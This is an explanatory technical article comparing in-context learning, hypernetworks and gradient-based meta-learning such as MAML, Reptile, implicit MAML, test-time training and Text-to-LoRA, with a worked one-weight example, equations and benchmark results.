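# In-context learning, hypernetworks and gradient-based meta-learning: three ways to adapt a model to a new task

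## What does it mean to adapt a model without retraining it?

Adapting a model means fitting an already trained model to a new task. The straightforward way is to collect data for the task and train the model again. This works, but it usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

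Three families of methods try to adapt a model with far less work than retraining it. In in-context learning, the user puts a few examples or a description of the task into the model's input, and the model's internal numbers, called weights, stay the same. A hypernetwork is a second neural network that takes in information about the task and outputs weights for the first. Gradient-based meta-learning finds starting weights from which a few short training steps are enough. All three do most of the computation beforehand, by training on many tasks, so that each later task needs little. Researchers call this amortisation, by analogy with spreading the price of a machine over everything it will make.

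### Tasks, support sets and queries

A task is one learning problem, such as sorting one person's mail into folders, predicting one patient's blood sugar, or answering questions about one document. The support set is the material that describes a new task to the model. It usually consists of inputs paired with correct outputs, but it can also be a written instruction or the document itself. A query is a new input from the same task that the adapted model has to answer.

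A model could learn very little from five examples if the next task could be anything. Every method here therefore assumes a task distribution, a family of tasks that supplies the training tasks and, the designer hopes, the future ones. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, point out that whole tasks then take the place of training examples. A system that has to adapt needs many tasks for training and some unseen tasks for a fair test, just as an ordinary image classifier needs many pictures for training and some unseen ones for testing.

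The work falls into three stages:

- Meta-training happens once. The designer samples a task, adapts the system to its support set, measures the error on queries from that same task, and changes the system so that this error falls. Then the loop repeats with another task. Ordinary training uses error on unseen data only as a check, whereas here it is the very quantity that training pushes down.
- Adaptation happens once for each new task, when its support set arrives.
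- Answering happens once for each query.

A service that receives a million queries about one document adapts the model once and answers a million times. Much of the practical difference between the three methods is in how they divide computation between adapting the model and answering queries.

### Weights, gradient steps, attention and adapters

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. The layout of the calculation, called its architecture, normally stays fixed, and the weights determine what output the network produces for a given input.

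Training changes the weights by gradient steps. A loss function scores how wrong the network's outputs are on some data. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and a gradient step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

new θ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss and α is the step size. A full training run repeats this step many times.

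Most language models are transformers, and attention is the transformer operation that matters most for adaptation. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes the steps. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query vector, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query vector with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to one, and outputs the average of the values weighted by those fractions. (Every token has a query vector, including the tokens of the support set, so a query vector is not a query in the sense above.) Attention is the only operation through which one token can affect another (*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, 2026), so anything that examples in a prompt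 contribute to an answer must pass through it.

A language model produces text one token at a time, and computing each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that it does not require their query vectors. Serving software therefore stores the keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The prefill phase processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache, and the decode phase then adds one token at a time. The cache grows with the length of the text. Requests that begin with the same text can share one cache, which *SwiftCache* (2026) calls prefix caching.

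The last piece is the LoRA adapter. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze a weight matrix W₀ and add to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. A matrix with 12,288 rows and columns, a size found in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. At rank four, where B has four columns and A has four rows, the two thin matrices together hold about 98,000. In Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 example, the file stored for each task shrinks from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An operator can switch tasks by subtracting one adapter and adding another.

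LoRA is a compact way to represent changes to a model's weights, not a fourth method of adaptation. In its ordinary form, it trains B and A by gradient steps, starting afresh for each task. Its compactness is particularly useful to a hypernetwork, since no practical network could output 175 billion weights one by one.

### One form for all three methods

Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, write all three methods in one form:

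prediction = f(x, g(D))

D is the support set and x is the query. In the adaptation stage, the function g turns D into a task-specific object without access to x. This object may be a set of weights, a short vector or the data itself. In the answering stage, the function f takes x and the object and produces the answer.

In every case, meta-training adjusts the learnable parts of f and g to minimize the loss L(y, f(x, g(D))), averaged over the tasks in the distribution and over the queries x and correct answers y within each task. The methods differ in which parts of f and g are learnable. In the table, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) is the standard gradient-based method, which Finn and colleagues introduced.

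| Method | What meta-training learns | What g does with the support set | What f does with a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | The starting weights | Takes a few gradient steps from that start | Runs a network of fixed layout with the adapted weights |
| Hypernetwork | The network g | Outputs weights directly | Runs a network of fixed layout with those weights |
| In-context learning | The network f | Passes on a copy | Processes the support set and the query together |

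In MAML, g is ordinary gradient descent, and only its starting point is learned. A hypernetwork replaces gradient descent with a trained network. With in-context learning, g does nothing, and all of the learned ability to adapt is in f.

Mittal and colleagues sort methods into three classes. They call a method parametric if f has a fixed form and g supplies its parameters, which covers both MAML and hypernetworks. In-context learning is implicit, because the trained f does everything without a separate description of the task. In an explicit method, g learns to compress the support set into a short vector and f learns to use such vectors. In their example, objects on different planets follow the same laws of motion and only the strength of gravity differs, so an explicit system would ideally learn the laws in f and use g to estimate one number per planet. In their tests, however, explicit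 systems did worse than parametric ones, which they attribute to the difficulty of training two parts that depend on each other.

The division between f and g is partly arbitrary. Any work that g does could move into f, but work that depends on the query cannot move into g, because g never receives the query. Mittal and colleagues therefore adopt the convention that g does all computation that does not depend on the query.

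If the convention is applied strictly, "a copy" in the table's last row is a simplification. Suppose the support set comes first in the prompt and the query after it. Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values of the support set cannot depend on anything that follows. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) uses this property to show that a stored cache gives the same output as processing the whole text again. The support set's KV cache is then a function of D alone, and by the convention it belongs to g. The model carries forward a heavily processed copy, with a key and a value for every token in every layer. This still differs from a hypernetwork, though less than the table suggests, because a hypernetwork's output has a fixed size however long the support set is, while the cache grows with every token. The argument holds only for text at the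 start of the prompt. If the query comes first, or if someone joins caches from passages processed separately, the stored entries are no longer the ones the model would have computed.

Statisticians have used a similar form for decades, in models whose coefficients vary with circumstances. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) brings these models together with meta-learning and prompting. In its notation, a context c determines parameters θ(c), and the prediction is f(x; θ(c)).

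### One small task, solved three ways

An example with a single weight shows the differences numerically. Each task is a noisy line through the origin, y = wx + noise. Across tasks, the slope w is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1. A new task has two support points, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is x = 3.

Both points lie exactly on the line y = 2x, so someone who knew nothing about other tasks would answer 6. The best answer is somewhat below 6, because slopes near 1 are more common than slopes near 2 and two noisy points are weak evidence.

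MAML first. Slopes in this family scatter evenly around 1, so meta-training would settle on w = 1 as the start. The loss on the support set, taking the mean of half the squared error, is

L(w) = ½ · [½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 4)²] = 1.25(w − 2)²

and its gradient is 2.5(w − 2). At w = 1 the gradient is −2.5. With a step size of 0.2, the first step moves w up by 0.5, to 1.5, and the prediction for x = 3 is 4.5. At the new position the gradient is −1.25, so the second step moves w to 1.75 and the prediction to 5.25. Every further step halves the remaining distance to 2. A third gives 5.625, and a long run ends at 6, by which time the starting point has stopped mattering. The number of steps thus decides how far the two support points outweigh the experience stored in the start.

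A hypernetwork has no such path to follow. It maps the two points straight to a value of w. Under squared error the best value it can output is the posterior mean, the average slope once the task distribution and the two points have both had their say:

w = (1 + Σxy) / (1 + Σx²) = (1 + 10) / (1 + 5) = 11/6 ≈ 1.83

The two sums run over the support points, and the extra 1 in the numerator and denominator comes from the task distribution. Nobody gives the network this formula, but a flexible enough network that minimises its average error over enough tasks will come to approximate it. The ideal hypernetwork stores 11/6, discards the points and predicts 3 × 11/6 = 5.5. A later query at x = 10 takes one multiplication.

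The ideal in-context learner also predicts 5.5, since it minimises the same error with the same information. But it stores no w. It can reach the answer by starting from what a typical task would give at x = 3, namely 3, and adding a correction for each support point. The points lie 1 and 2 above the typical line y = x. Each of these gaps counts in proportion to the product of the support input and the query input, divided by the same 6 as before:

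3 + (1 × 3 / 6) × 1 + (2 × 3 / 6) × 2 = 3 + 0.5 + 2 = 5.5

For a query at x = 10, it goes back to both points and forms a new sum. The arithmetic resembles attention because the product of the query and each stored example determines how much that example counts. This resemblance doesn't show that trained transformers compute this way. The two routes would also agree for other numbers. Yao and colleagues prove a much more general equivalence between adapting parameters and routing information from the context, provided that the loss is squared error, the final prediction is linear and the features are fixed.

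MAML's 5.25 should not count against it too heavily, because a step size of one third would have reached 11/6 in a single step. But the right step size depends on the support inputs. If both points had been at x = 1, it would have been two thirds. No single fixed step size is right for both cases, while a trained hypernetwork can adjust to each.

The example also favors the hypernetwork, because one number, the slope, fully describes each task. If some tasks were curves, a hypernetwork that could output only a slope could do no better than the best straight line. An in-context learner isn't limited to straight lines, so it could fit the curves if its meta-training had included them.

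### Where the methods came from

Hypernetworks, the oldest of the three ideas, go back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's "fast weights". Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, described a slowly learning network whose outputs change the weights of a second network at every time step. In one experiment, the pair learned within 6,000 time steps to use the second network's temporary weights to remember in which of three slots a driver had parked a car, despite a stream of distracting inputs. Researchers usually cite his article of the following year, *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992). Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, credited that work, applied the idea to modern image and text models and gave it its present name. Their hypernetworks took as input a learned code for one layer of the main network, or the running state of a recurrent network,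 so they did not yet adapt a model to a new task. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) uses the term more broadly, so that the input can be a task description. Several early meta-learning systems learned the rule for updating the weights, but MAML, which Finn and colleagues published in 2017, kept ordinary gradient descent and learned only the initial weights. In 2020 Brown and colleagues made in-context learning famous by showing that GPT-3, trained only to predict the next token of text, could take on many new tasks from the examples that fitted in its prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them. Irie and Gershman point to an earlier case from 2001, when Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network to do regression from examples while its weights stayed fixed.

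### What "meta-learning" and "without retraining" mean

Different research traditions use different vocabularies. Brown and colleagues use "meta-learning" for a structure of two loops. The outer loop is the slow training that builds general skills, and the inner loop is the quick adaptation within a single input, which they call "in-context learning". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, instead assigns the pretrained model to the inner loop and the examples in the prompt to the outer one. It calls in-context learning a static form of meta-learning because the weights do not change. Readers therefore need to check how each paper defines the two loops.

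Irie and Gershman define meta-learning broadly, as using experience of learning to gain or improve the ability to learn. By that definition, all three methods are meta-learning. They add that in-context learning in language models is unsurprising, since next-token prediction already has the required form, in which the model makes a prediction, receives the true token as its next input, and predicts again. Internet text would then supply the many tasks. "Gradient-based meta-learning" is the safer name for MAML and its relatives, because many authors use "meta-learning" to mean only those methods.

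Here, "without retraining" means that none of the three methods needs a full training run, with its own large dataset, for each task. The model's weights may still change. MAML updates them, possibly all of them, and a hypernetwork supplies new values for some or all of them. Only in-context learning leaves every weight unchanged. There is no sharp boundary between MAML and retraining, because a few gradient steps from a prepared start are clearly not retraining, while a few thousand are ordinary fine-tuning with a good initialisation.

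Brown and colleagues chose their terms, including "in-context learning", to leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one it saw in training.

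## How does gradient-based meta-learning prepare a model to learn quickly?

MAML uses the meta-training loop from the previous section to choose a network's starting weights. Only the error after the gradient steps counts, however badly the network does before them. Finn and colleagues set out the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Sample a batch of tasks from the task distribution.
2. For each task, begin at the shared weights θ and take a gradient step on the support set. This gives adapted weights φ = θ − α∇L_S(θ), where L_S is the loss on the support set.
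3. Draw fresh examples from the same task as queries, and measure the loss L_Q(φ) of the adapted weights on them.
4. Add up the query losses of all the tasks in the batch and move θ a small step in the direction that lowers the sum. Then discard the adapted weights and begin again with new tasks.

Step 2 is the inner loop, which may contain several gradient steps, and the cycle around it is the outer loop.

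Finn and colleagues tested MAML on Omniglot, which has 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and MiniImageNet, which has photographs in 100 classes. Later papers kept using both collections. In a "5-way 1-shot" task, the network receives one labelled picture from each of five unfamiliar classes and must sort further pictures into those classes, so guessing scores 20%. On MiniImageNet, MAML scored 48.7%, compared with 28.9% for a baseline that fine-tuned a conventionally trained network. With five labelled pictures per class, the scores were 63.1% and 49.8%.

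### A gradient through a gradient

Step 4 uses the gradient of the query loss with respect to θ, but the query loss depends on θ only through φ. Computing this gradient with the chain rule therefore requires knowing how φ changes when θ changes slightly.

φ = θ − α∇L_S(θ)

The first term moves one for one with θ, which contributes the identity matrix I. The second term moves because the support gradient has a different value at a different starting point. The rate at which a gradient changes is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of L_S. So

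dφ/dθ = I − αH

outer gradient = (I − αH) ∇L_Q(φ)

In the one-weight example from the previous section, the support loss was 1.25(w − 2)², which has second derivative 2.5, and the step size was 0.2. The factor is therefore 1 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. One inner step takes a starting weight of 1 to 1.5 and a starting weight of 1.1 to 1.55, so moving the start by 0.1 moves the adapted weight by only 0.05.

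For a network with a million weights, H would have a trillion entries. The software never computes H in full, because the calculation only requires the product of H with one vector, which an extra backward pass through the network can compute.

With k inner steps, the factors multiply, as Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, show:

outer gradient = (I − αH₀)(I − αH₁) … (I − αHₖ₋₁) ∇L_Q(φₖ)

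Here Hⱼ is the Hessian at the weights reached after j steps. To compute the product, the software must store the intermediate results of every inner step until the backward pass, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. In *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019) found that a small four-layer network trained on Omniglot filled a 12-gigabyte graphics card at about 16 inner steps.

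Long inner loops also weaken the gradient that the outer loop uses, because the starting weights affect the final weights less with every step. In the one-weight example, the starting weight's influence shrinks to a thousandth after ten steps, so the outer loop receives almost no gradient.

### What the variants leave out

First-order MAML drops all the factors and uses ∇L_Q(φ) as the outer gradient. With a single weight this only changes the gradient's length, but with many weights it also changes the direction. Finn and colleagues were surprised by how little this mattered on MiniImageNet, where the first-order version scored 48.1% and ran about 33% faster. They suggest the reason is that networks of this type are close to linear in most places, so their second derivatives are near zero. The shortcut did more harm in 20-way 1-shot tasks on Omniglot, where Nichol and colleagues report 89.4%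 for the first-order version and 95.8% for full MAML.

Nichol and colleagues also explain why the shortcut works at all. Suppose the inner loop takes one small step on one batch of data and the outer loss uses a second batch from the same task. Expanding the outer gradient in powers of α gives, on average,

full MAML: G − 2αC

first-order MAML: G − αC

G is the ordinary gradient for training on all tasks at once. C is the direction that increases agreement between the gradients from the two batches. It has a minus sign in the outer gradient, and training moves against that gradient, so θ moves towards agreement. When the two gradients agree, a step that helps on the support set also helps on the queries. First-order MAML keeps half of the C term because it still computes the query gradient at the adapted weights.

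Reptile, which Nichol and colleagues introduced, is simpler still. It trains on one task for several steps and then moves the start part of the way towards wherever training ended:

new θ = θ + ε(φ − θ)

Reptile needs no separate queries and no second derivatives. With only one inner step, it would be the same as ordinary training on the average task. This can be useless. If the tasks are sine waves with random phases, for example, the average task is a flat line at zero. With more steps, the term C appears again. Reptile scored 50.0% on 5-way 1-shot MiniImageNet, slightly above MAML, when all the test pictures were classified together and shared normalisation statistics, as Finn and colleagues had done for MAML. It scored 47.1% when each test picture was classified alone, a larger difference than the choice between the three algorithms made.

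Implicit MAML keeps the second derivatives and gets rid of the stored path. Instead of taking a fixed number of steps, its inner loop looks for the weights φ that minimise

L_S(φ) + (λ/2)‖φ − θ‖²

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the start, and λ sets its strength. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇L_S(φ) + λ(φ − θ) = 0. Differentiating this equation with respect to θ gives

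dφ/dθ = (I + H/λ)⁻¹

where H is now the Hessian at φ. Nothing in the expression depends on how the optimiser got there. It can take a hundred steps, and memory use stays within a small multiple of what a single gradient needs. The remaining work is to solve a system of linear equations approximately, for which Rajeswaran and colleagues used five steps of a standard iterative solver.

The penalty also solves a problem in the one-weight example, where no fixed step size suited every support set. With the start at 1 and λ = 0.5, the penalised minimum is 11/6, the ideal slope, and the same λ gives the ideal slope for any other pair of support points. With this λ, the penalty weighs the start against the data exactly as the task distribution does. In real networks, the match is not exact. On MiniImageNet, the better version of implicit MAML scored 49.3% against MAML's 48.7%, with margins of error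 of nearly two points on each, so the reason to prefer it is its lower memory use rather than its accuracy.

In CAVIA (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2018, *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning*), the inner loop updates only a short context vector, which starts at zero and enters the network as an additional input. The outer loop trains all the other weights and still needs second derivatives. When each task was a sine wave, the error fell sharply as the vector grew from one number to two and barely moved after that, which makes sense because the waves can be told apart by amplitude and phase alone. A small vector is also less likely than a whole network to overfit a handful of examples. Zintgraf and colleagues also noticed that some popular benchmarks required very little adaptation.

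### Fast learning or good features?

MAML's learned initialization could be useful for two reasons. It might let the inner steps reshape the network's internal features for each task, or it might already contain features that suit every task, so that hardly anything needs to change. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu et al., 2019) tried to distinguish between these explanations. It treated the last layer, or head, separately because the head has to change in either case, since its first output may stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next.

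Raghu and colleagues trained networks with MAML as usual and then, at test time, blocked the inner updates in every layer except the head. On 5-way MiniImageNet, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They also compared each layer's outputs before and after adaptation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The layers below the head scored above 0.9, and the head scored below 0.5. They concluded that MAML mostly reuses features. The evidence supports this, although adapting the lower layers did help a little with five examples per class, since the two-point drop without it is larger than the variation between runs.

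The finding led to ANIL, short for "almost no inner loop", which also limits the inner steps to the head during meta-training. It scored 46.7% and 61.5% on the same two tests and did better than MAML on Omniglot. Its iterations ran 1.7 times as fast as MAML's in training and 4.1 times as fast at test time. Finn and colleagues had already written in 2017 that adjusting mainly the top layer might be enough if the features were good.

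If MAML's success depends mostly on its features, ordinary pretraining might work just as well. Chen and colleagues (2019) and Tian and colleagues (2020) trained an image network in the conventional way and fitted a simple classifier to its features for each new task. This matched MAML on the standard image benchmarks, which suggests that the fine-tuning baseline that scored 28.9% in Finn and colleagues' comparison was weak.

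Replies to these results mostly concern how far they generalize. The benchmarks take their training and test classes from the same collection of images, where reusing features should work best. *Meta-ticket* (2022) points to BOIL, a method that reverses ANIL by freezing the head and adapting the layers below it. BOIL beat both MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different dataset, which suggests that feature reuse is partly a result of easy tests. The kind of pretraining matters too. Raghu and colleagues found that features from multitask training, a common baseline, did worse than those of a network with random weights. Some fields also have too little data to pretrain a large network. *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (Babu, 2025) gives computational chemistry, immunology and medical imaging as examples, and reports that MAML can still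 produce transferable starting points when it trains a hypernetwork.

### Why large language models mostly did without MAML

The most obvious reason is memory. One copy of GPT-3's weights takes 350 gigabytes, so a plain implementation of MAML with five inner steps would have to hold 1.75 terabytes of intermediate weights, not counting anything else the backward pass needs. Another reason is data. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) points out that MAML's inner loop learns from a whole dataset at a time, so its outer loop needs a large collection of datasets.

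Gradient-based meta-learning was also less useful for language models because pretraining on internet text already gave them broadly useful features, which is what MAML had mainly provided on images. Few-shot prompting then let them handle many new tasks without gradient steps, and LoRA reduced the computing resources needed to fine-tune them for the rest.

### Learning while reading

Tandon and colleagues found a way around the shortage of datasets by treating every long text as a task. Their method, TTT-E2E, is a form of test-time training: the model takes gradient steps on the text it is reading. The support set is everything read so far, and the queries are the tokens that come next. Each batch of about 1,000 tokens therefore serves twice. The model first predicts the batch with its current weights, and then takes a gradient step on those same predictions:

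Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η∇ℓᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁)

Here ℓᵢ is the next-token loss on batch i and η is the step size. Meta-training adjusts the starting weights W₀ to minimise the average of ℓᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁) over all batches and many texts. This is MAML's outer loop, and its gradient passes back through every update.

In an older technique called dynamic evaluation, language models also train on their own input, and other systems do so on few-shot puzzles, but both start from conventionally trained weights. In a small experiment, Tandon and colleagues removed all the attention layers from a transformer, so it could use only the current token and what it had stored in its weights. Gradient steps improved its text prediction only slightly from an ordinary start, but from a meta-learned start they made it almost as good as a transformer with full attention.

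The full-size design keeps attention but limits it to the most recent 8,000 tokens. The gradient steps change only the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and only in the last quarter of the network. Updating the attention layers made meta-training unstable. Each updated block also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. A text of 128,000 tokens takes 128 inner steps, far more than MAML's usual handful, so the software recomputes parts of the computation when needed instead of storing everything.

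With 3 billion parameters, TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length it processed the prompt 2.7 times as fast. Some of the advantage in loss doesn't come from learning from the text, because it already appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model has taken a gradient step. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights only have to predict the next batch well, since later updates will handle later text, while an ordinary model's weights have to predict all text well. The advantage also holds steady as texts get longer, which is better evidence that the updates work, since competing methods that use a fixed amount of computation per token, such as Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fall further behind full attention.

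Exact recall is different. In one test, the model has to find a pass-key hidden in a long, irrelevant text. The table shows the scores and the share of the text within the 8,000-token attention window.

| Text length (tokens) | Share inside the window | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 100% |
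| 128,000 | 6.3% | 6% | 99% |

TTT-E2E finds the key about as often as the key falls inside the window. A model with the same window but no gradient steps scores nearly the same. The updates evidently keep information that helps predict later text in general, and an arbitrary string like the key doesn't help with that.

Another experiment bears on the dispute over feature reuse. In a 24-layer model, updating the last six layers was enough to keep up with full attention as texts grew longer, but updating only the last one or three was not. ANIL could restrict learning to the head because an image task mostly requires attaching new labels to features the model has already learned, while storing the contents of a book requires updating more layers.

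The main drawback is training time. Meta-training on 8,000-token texts, the length used for most pretraining, took 3.4 times as long as training with full attention, partly because the standard fast attention software can't compute gradients of gradients. Tandon and colleagues suggested starting from a pretrained transformer and meta-training only at the end, but did not try it.

### Work since then

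Several papers in 2026 tried to reduce the computation test-time training needs or make it easier to add to a model. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) adds it to existing language models by training them further on about 35 billion tokens. The adapted models scored higher on RULER, a set of long-context tests, than models given the same further training without it. The gains held at every length tested for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) still uses next-token prediction to guide its updates but avoids sending full gradients through every adapted layer, which would take a lot of computation and prevent the model from processing chunks of text in parallel.

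Poor recall may not be inherent to the approach either. In *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026), models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on texts of 2,000 tokens, reliably retrieved hidden items from texts of up to 16,000 tokens. Those texts were much shorter than the ones on which TTT-E2E failed badly.

*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the inner gradient steps with a "sleep" phase after each window of text. The model runs extra forward passes over the window to refine the stored keys and values, while its weights stay fixed. Training passes gradients back through this refinement, so the model learns to refine the keys and values in ways that lower the loss on later windows. On unfamiliar code, a 1.2-billion-parameter model with one extra pass needed 2.1 times less context to reach the same loss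 as a model without sleep, and with three extra passes it needed 2.4 times less. Models that sleep do slightly worse than the baseline in the first window, and their advantage appears only after the first sleep and then grows, which is the reverse of TTT-E2E's pattern. This makes the advantage easier to attribute to adaptation. Training takes about two to four times as much compute, depending on the number of passes.

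### Learning the update rule

Learned plasticity trains the rule for updating weights instead of their starting values. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (Chaudhary, 2025) gives a transformer temporary weights that start at zero for each new sequence and change at every step. Meta-training determines how strongly each connection changes and when. One version uses a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, and another takes gradient steps on a loss that the network generates itself.

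The Hebbian version did best at 5-way 1-shot image classification, scoring 31.9% on CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs, against 28.9% for the unmodified transformer and 27.4% for the gradient version. On a simpler task of remembering five pairs of cues and rewards, the unmodified transformer did best. These experiments were very small, with three runs each and at most 500 training episodes for the image tasks, so they are weak evidence about which rule is better. On 5-way 1-shot Omniglot, where guessing scores 20%, the Hebbian version scored 23.7%, compared with 98.7% for MAML in 2017.

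## How does a hypernetwork write weights for a new task?

MAML and test-time training compute gradients for each new task. A hypernetwork instead outputs the new weights in one forward pass, which takes well under a second in recent language-model systems. The main obstacle has been the size of the output.

### Making the output small enough

A fully connected layer has one weight for every pair of input and output. If the last layer of a hypernetwork is fully connected and turns 512 numbers into the weights of another network, it has 512 times as many weights as that network. This is manageable when that network is small, and MotherNet, a hypernetwork for tabular data, outputs a whole small classifier. But Qwen3-4B, the language model that Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, has 4.02 billion weights, so the last layer alone would need about two trillion.

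Most recent systems therefore output only the thin matrices A and B of a LoRA adapter. Zhong and colleagues' adapters for Qwen3-4B have rank 16 and cover the three MLP matrices in each of the model's 36 layers. Each adapter has 21.2 million parameters, about half a percent of the model's total. Even so, a single layer that generated all of these parameters at once from 512 inputs would be more than twice the size of Qwen3-4B.

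Sharing one generator across layers removes most of the hypernetwork's remaining parameters. The hypernetwork runs once for each matrix, takes a code identifying that matrix as an extra input, and outputs only that matrix's factors. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) describes an early example, in which the generator receives a list of a dialect's features and a number that identifies the layer and the type of matrix.

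| What the last layer outputs at once | Numbers in the output | Weights in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight of Qwen3-4B | 4.02 billion | 2.1 trillion |
| Rank-16 adapters for all 108 MLP matrices | 21.2 million | 10.9 billion |
| A rank-16 adapter for one matrix | 196,608 | 101 million |

The generator can output even fewer numbers if it leaves the matrix unchanged and supplies only a multiplier (scale) and an offset (shift) for each of the matrix's outputs. For a matrix with 9,728 outputs, that is 19,456 numbers, a tenth as many as the rank-16 adapter. Ha and colleagues adapted recurrent networks this way in 2016. *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2026 system that generates only coefficients for the gates inside each MLP layer.

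However, scaling can only strengthen or weaken what a layer already computes. Liu and colleagues trained several kinds of adapter by ordinary gradient steps to answer questions about a text. After 20 passes over the same ten practice conversations, LoRA reached an F1 score of 58.5, while IA3, which learns only multipliers, reached 38.3. (F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match a reference answer, penalising both missing and extra words.) Scaling appears to be a poor way to store new facts, though it may be enough to change a model's style.

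### Text-to-LoRA: an adapter from a description

*Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) used a hypernetwork to turn written task descriptions into small additional layers for a language model. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to LoRA adapters. As *LoRA Adapters On Tap* explains, a separate embedding model converts the description into a vector. The hypernetwork combines this vector with a code for the layer and outputs an adapter for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion weights, without any examples from the user.

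The Decoder's *new method adapts language models without training* describes three sizes of the system. The largest, with 55 million weights, produces A and B together. The middle one, with 34 million, uses a single output layer for both, and the smallest, with 5 million, generates one rank at a time. In all three, most of the weights are in the output layer, so the size problem still determines the design.

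Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork H in two ways. One is to copy existing adapters. For each task with description t, they first train an ordinary adapter (A*, B*) and then minimise

distance between H(t) and (A*, B*)

The other way is to minimise the task loss. They insert the generated adapter into the frozen model, run the model on the task's training examples, and pass the gradient back through the model to the hypernetwork:

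L(y, f(x; θ + H(t)))

Here θ is the frozen model's weights, x an input and y its correct answer.

Training a hypernetwork to copy existing adapters works well for storing them. Atopia Wiki's *Source*, a summary of the paper, reports that a hypernetwork trained to copy nine adapters averaged 73.4% on their tasks, against 73.0% for the originals. The method can also pack hundreds of adapters into one network, with some loss of detail. But the hypernetwork had trained on the nine tasks, so its scores measure compression rather than adaptation to new tasks.

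For new tasks, Charakorn and colleagues found that training on the task loss generalised better. One likely reason is that an adapter's numbers are not unique. For any invertible matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

so two adapters can change a model identically and still look quite different. Copying penalises the hypernetwork for such harmless differences, while the task loss penalises only bad answers.

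The version trained on the task loss used 479 tasks from Super-Natural Instructions, a public collection. According to the same summary, its middle-sized variant averaged 73.5% on eight benchmarks outside the training set. This average covers different tests from the 73.4% above, so the similar scores are not evidence that new tasks are as easy as old ones. Scores on unseen tasks rose with the number of training tasks. They fell when the description did not match the benchmark, which suggests that the hypernetwork uses the description rather than producing one generally helpful adapter for every task.

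A short description can specify how the model should behave, but it can't supply facts it doesn't contain. Text-to-LoRA also performed poorly when its developers later gave it whole documents, and they attributed this to its narrow training data.

### Context distillation

A document can go into a model's weights through context distillation, which starts with two copies of one model. The first copy, called the teacher, receives a document c and a question x. The second, the student, receives only the question. Training changes the student's weights θ_c so that its answers resemble the teacher's:

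minimise KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θc(y | x) )

Each p is a probability distribution over answers y. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how far the student's distribution q is from the teacher's distribution p and is zero only when the two are equal. The student learns more from matching the whole distribution than from matching only the most likely answer, because it also learns the probabilities the teacher assigns to the other answers.

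If training uses only one question, the student may memorise that answer and learn little else from the document. Training therefore usually averages the loss over many questions about the document, written by a language model. This covers more of the document, but each new document requires new questions, new answers and many gradient steps.

Doc-to-LoRA, which Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) introduced in February 2026, carries out this process once, in meta-training. It replaces the separately trained weights with the output of a hypernetwork H and averages the same loss over a large collection of documents:

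minimise the average of KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ+H(c)(y | x) )

Only the hypernetwork's own weights change. This is the usual meta-training loop, with a distillation loss in place of correct answers.

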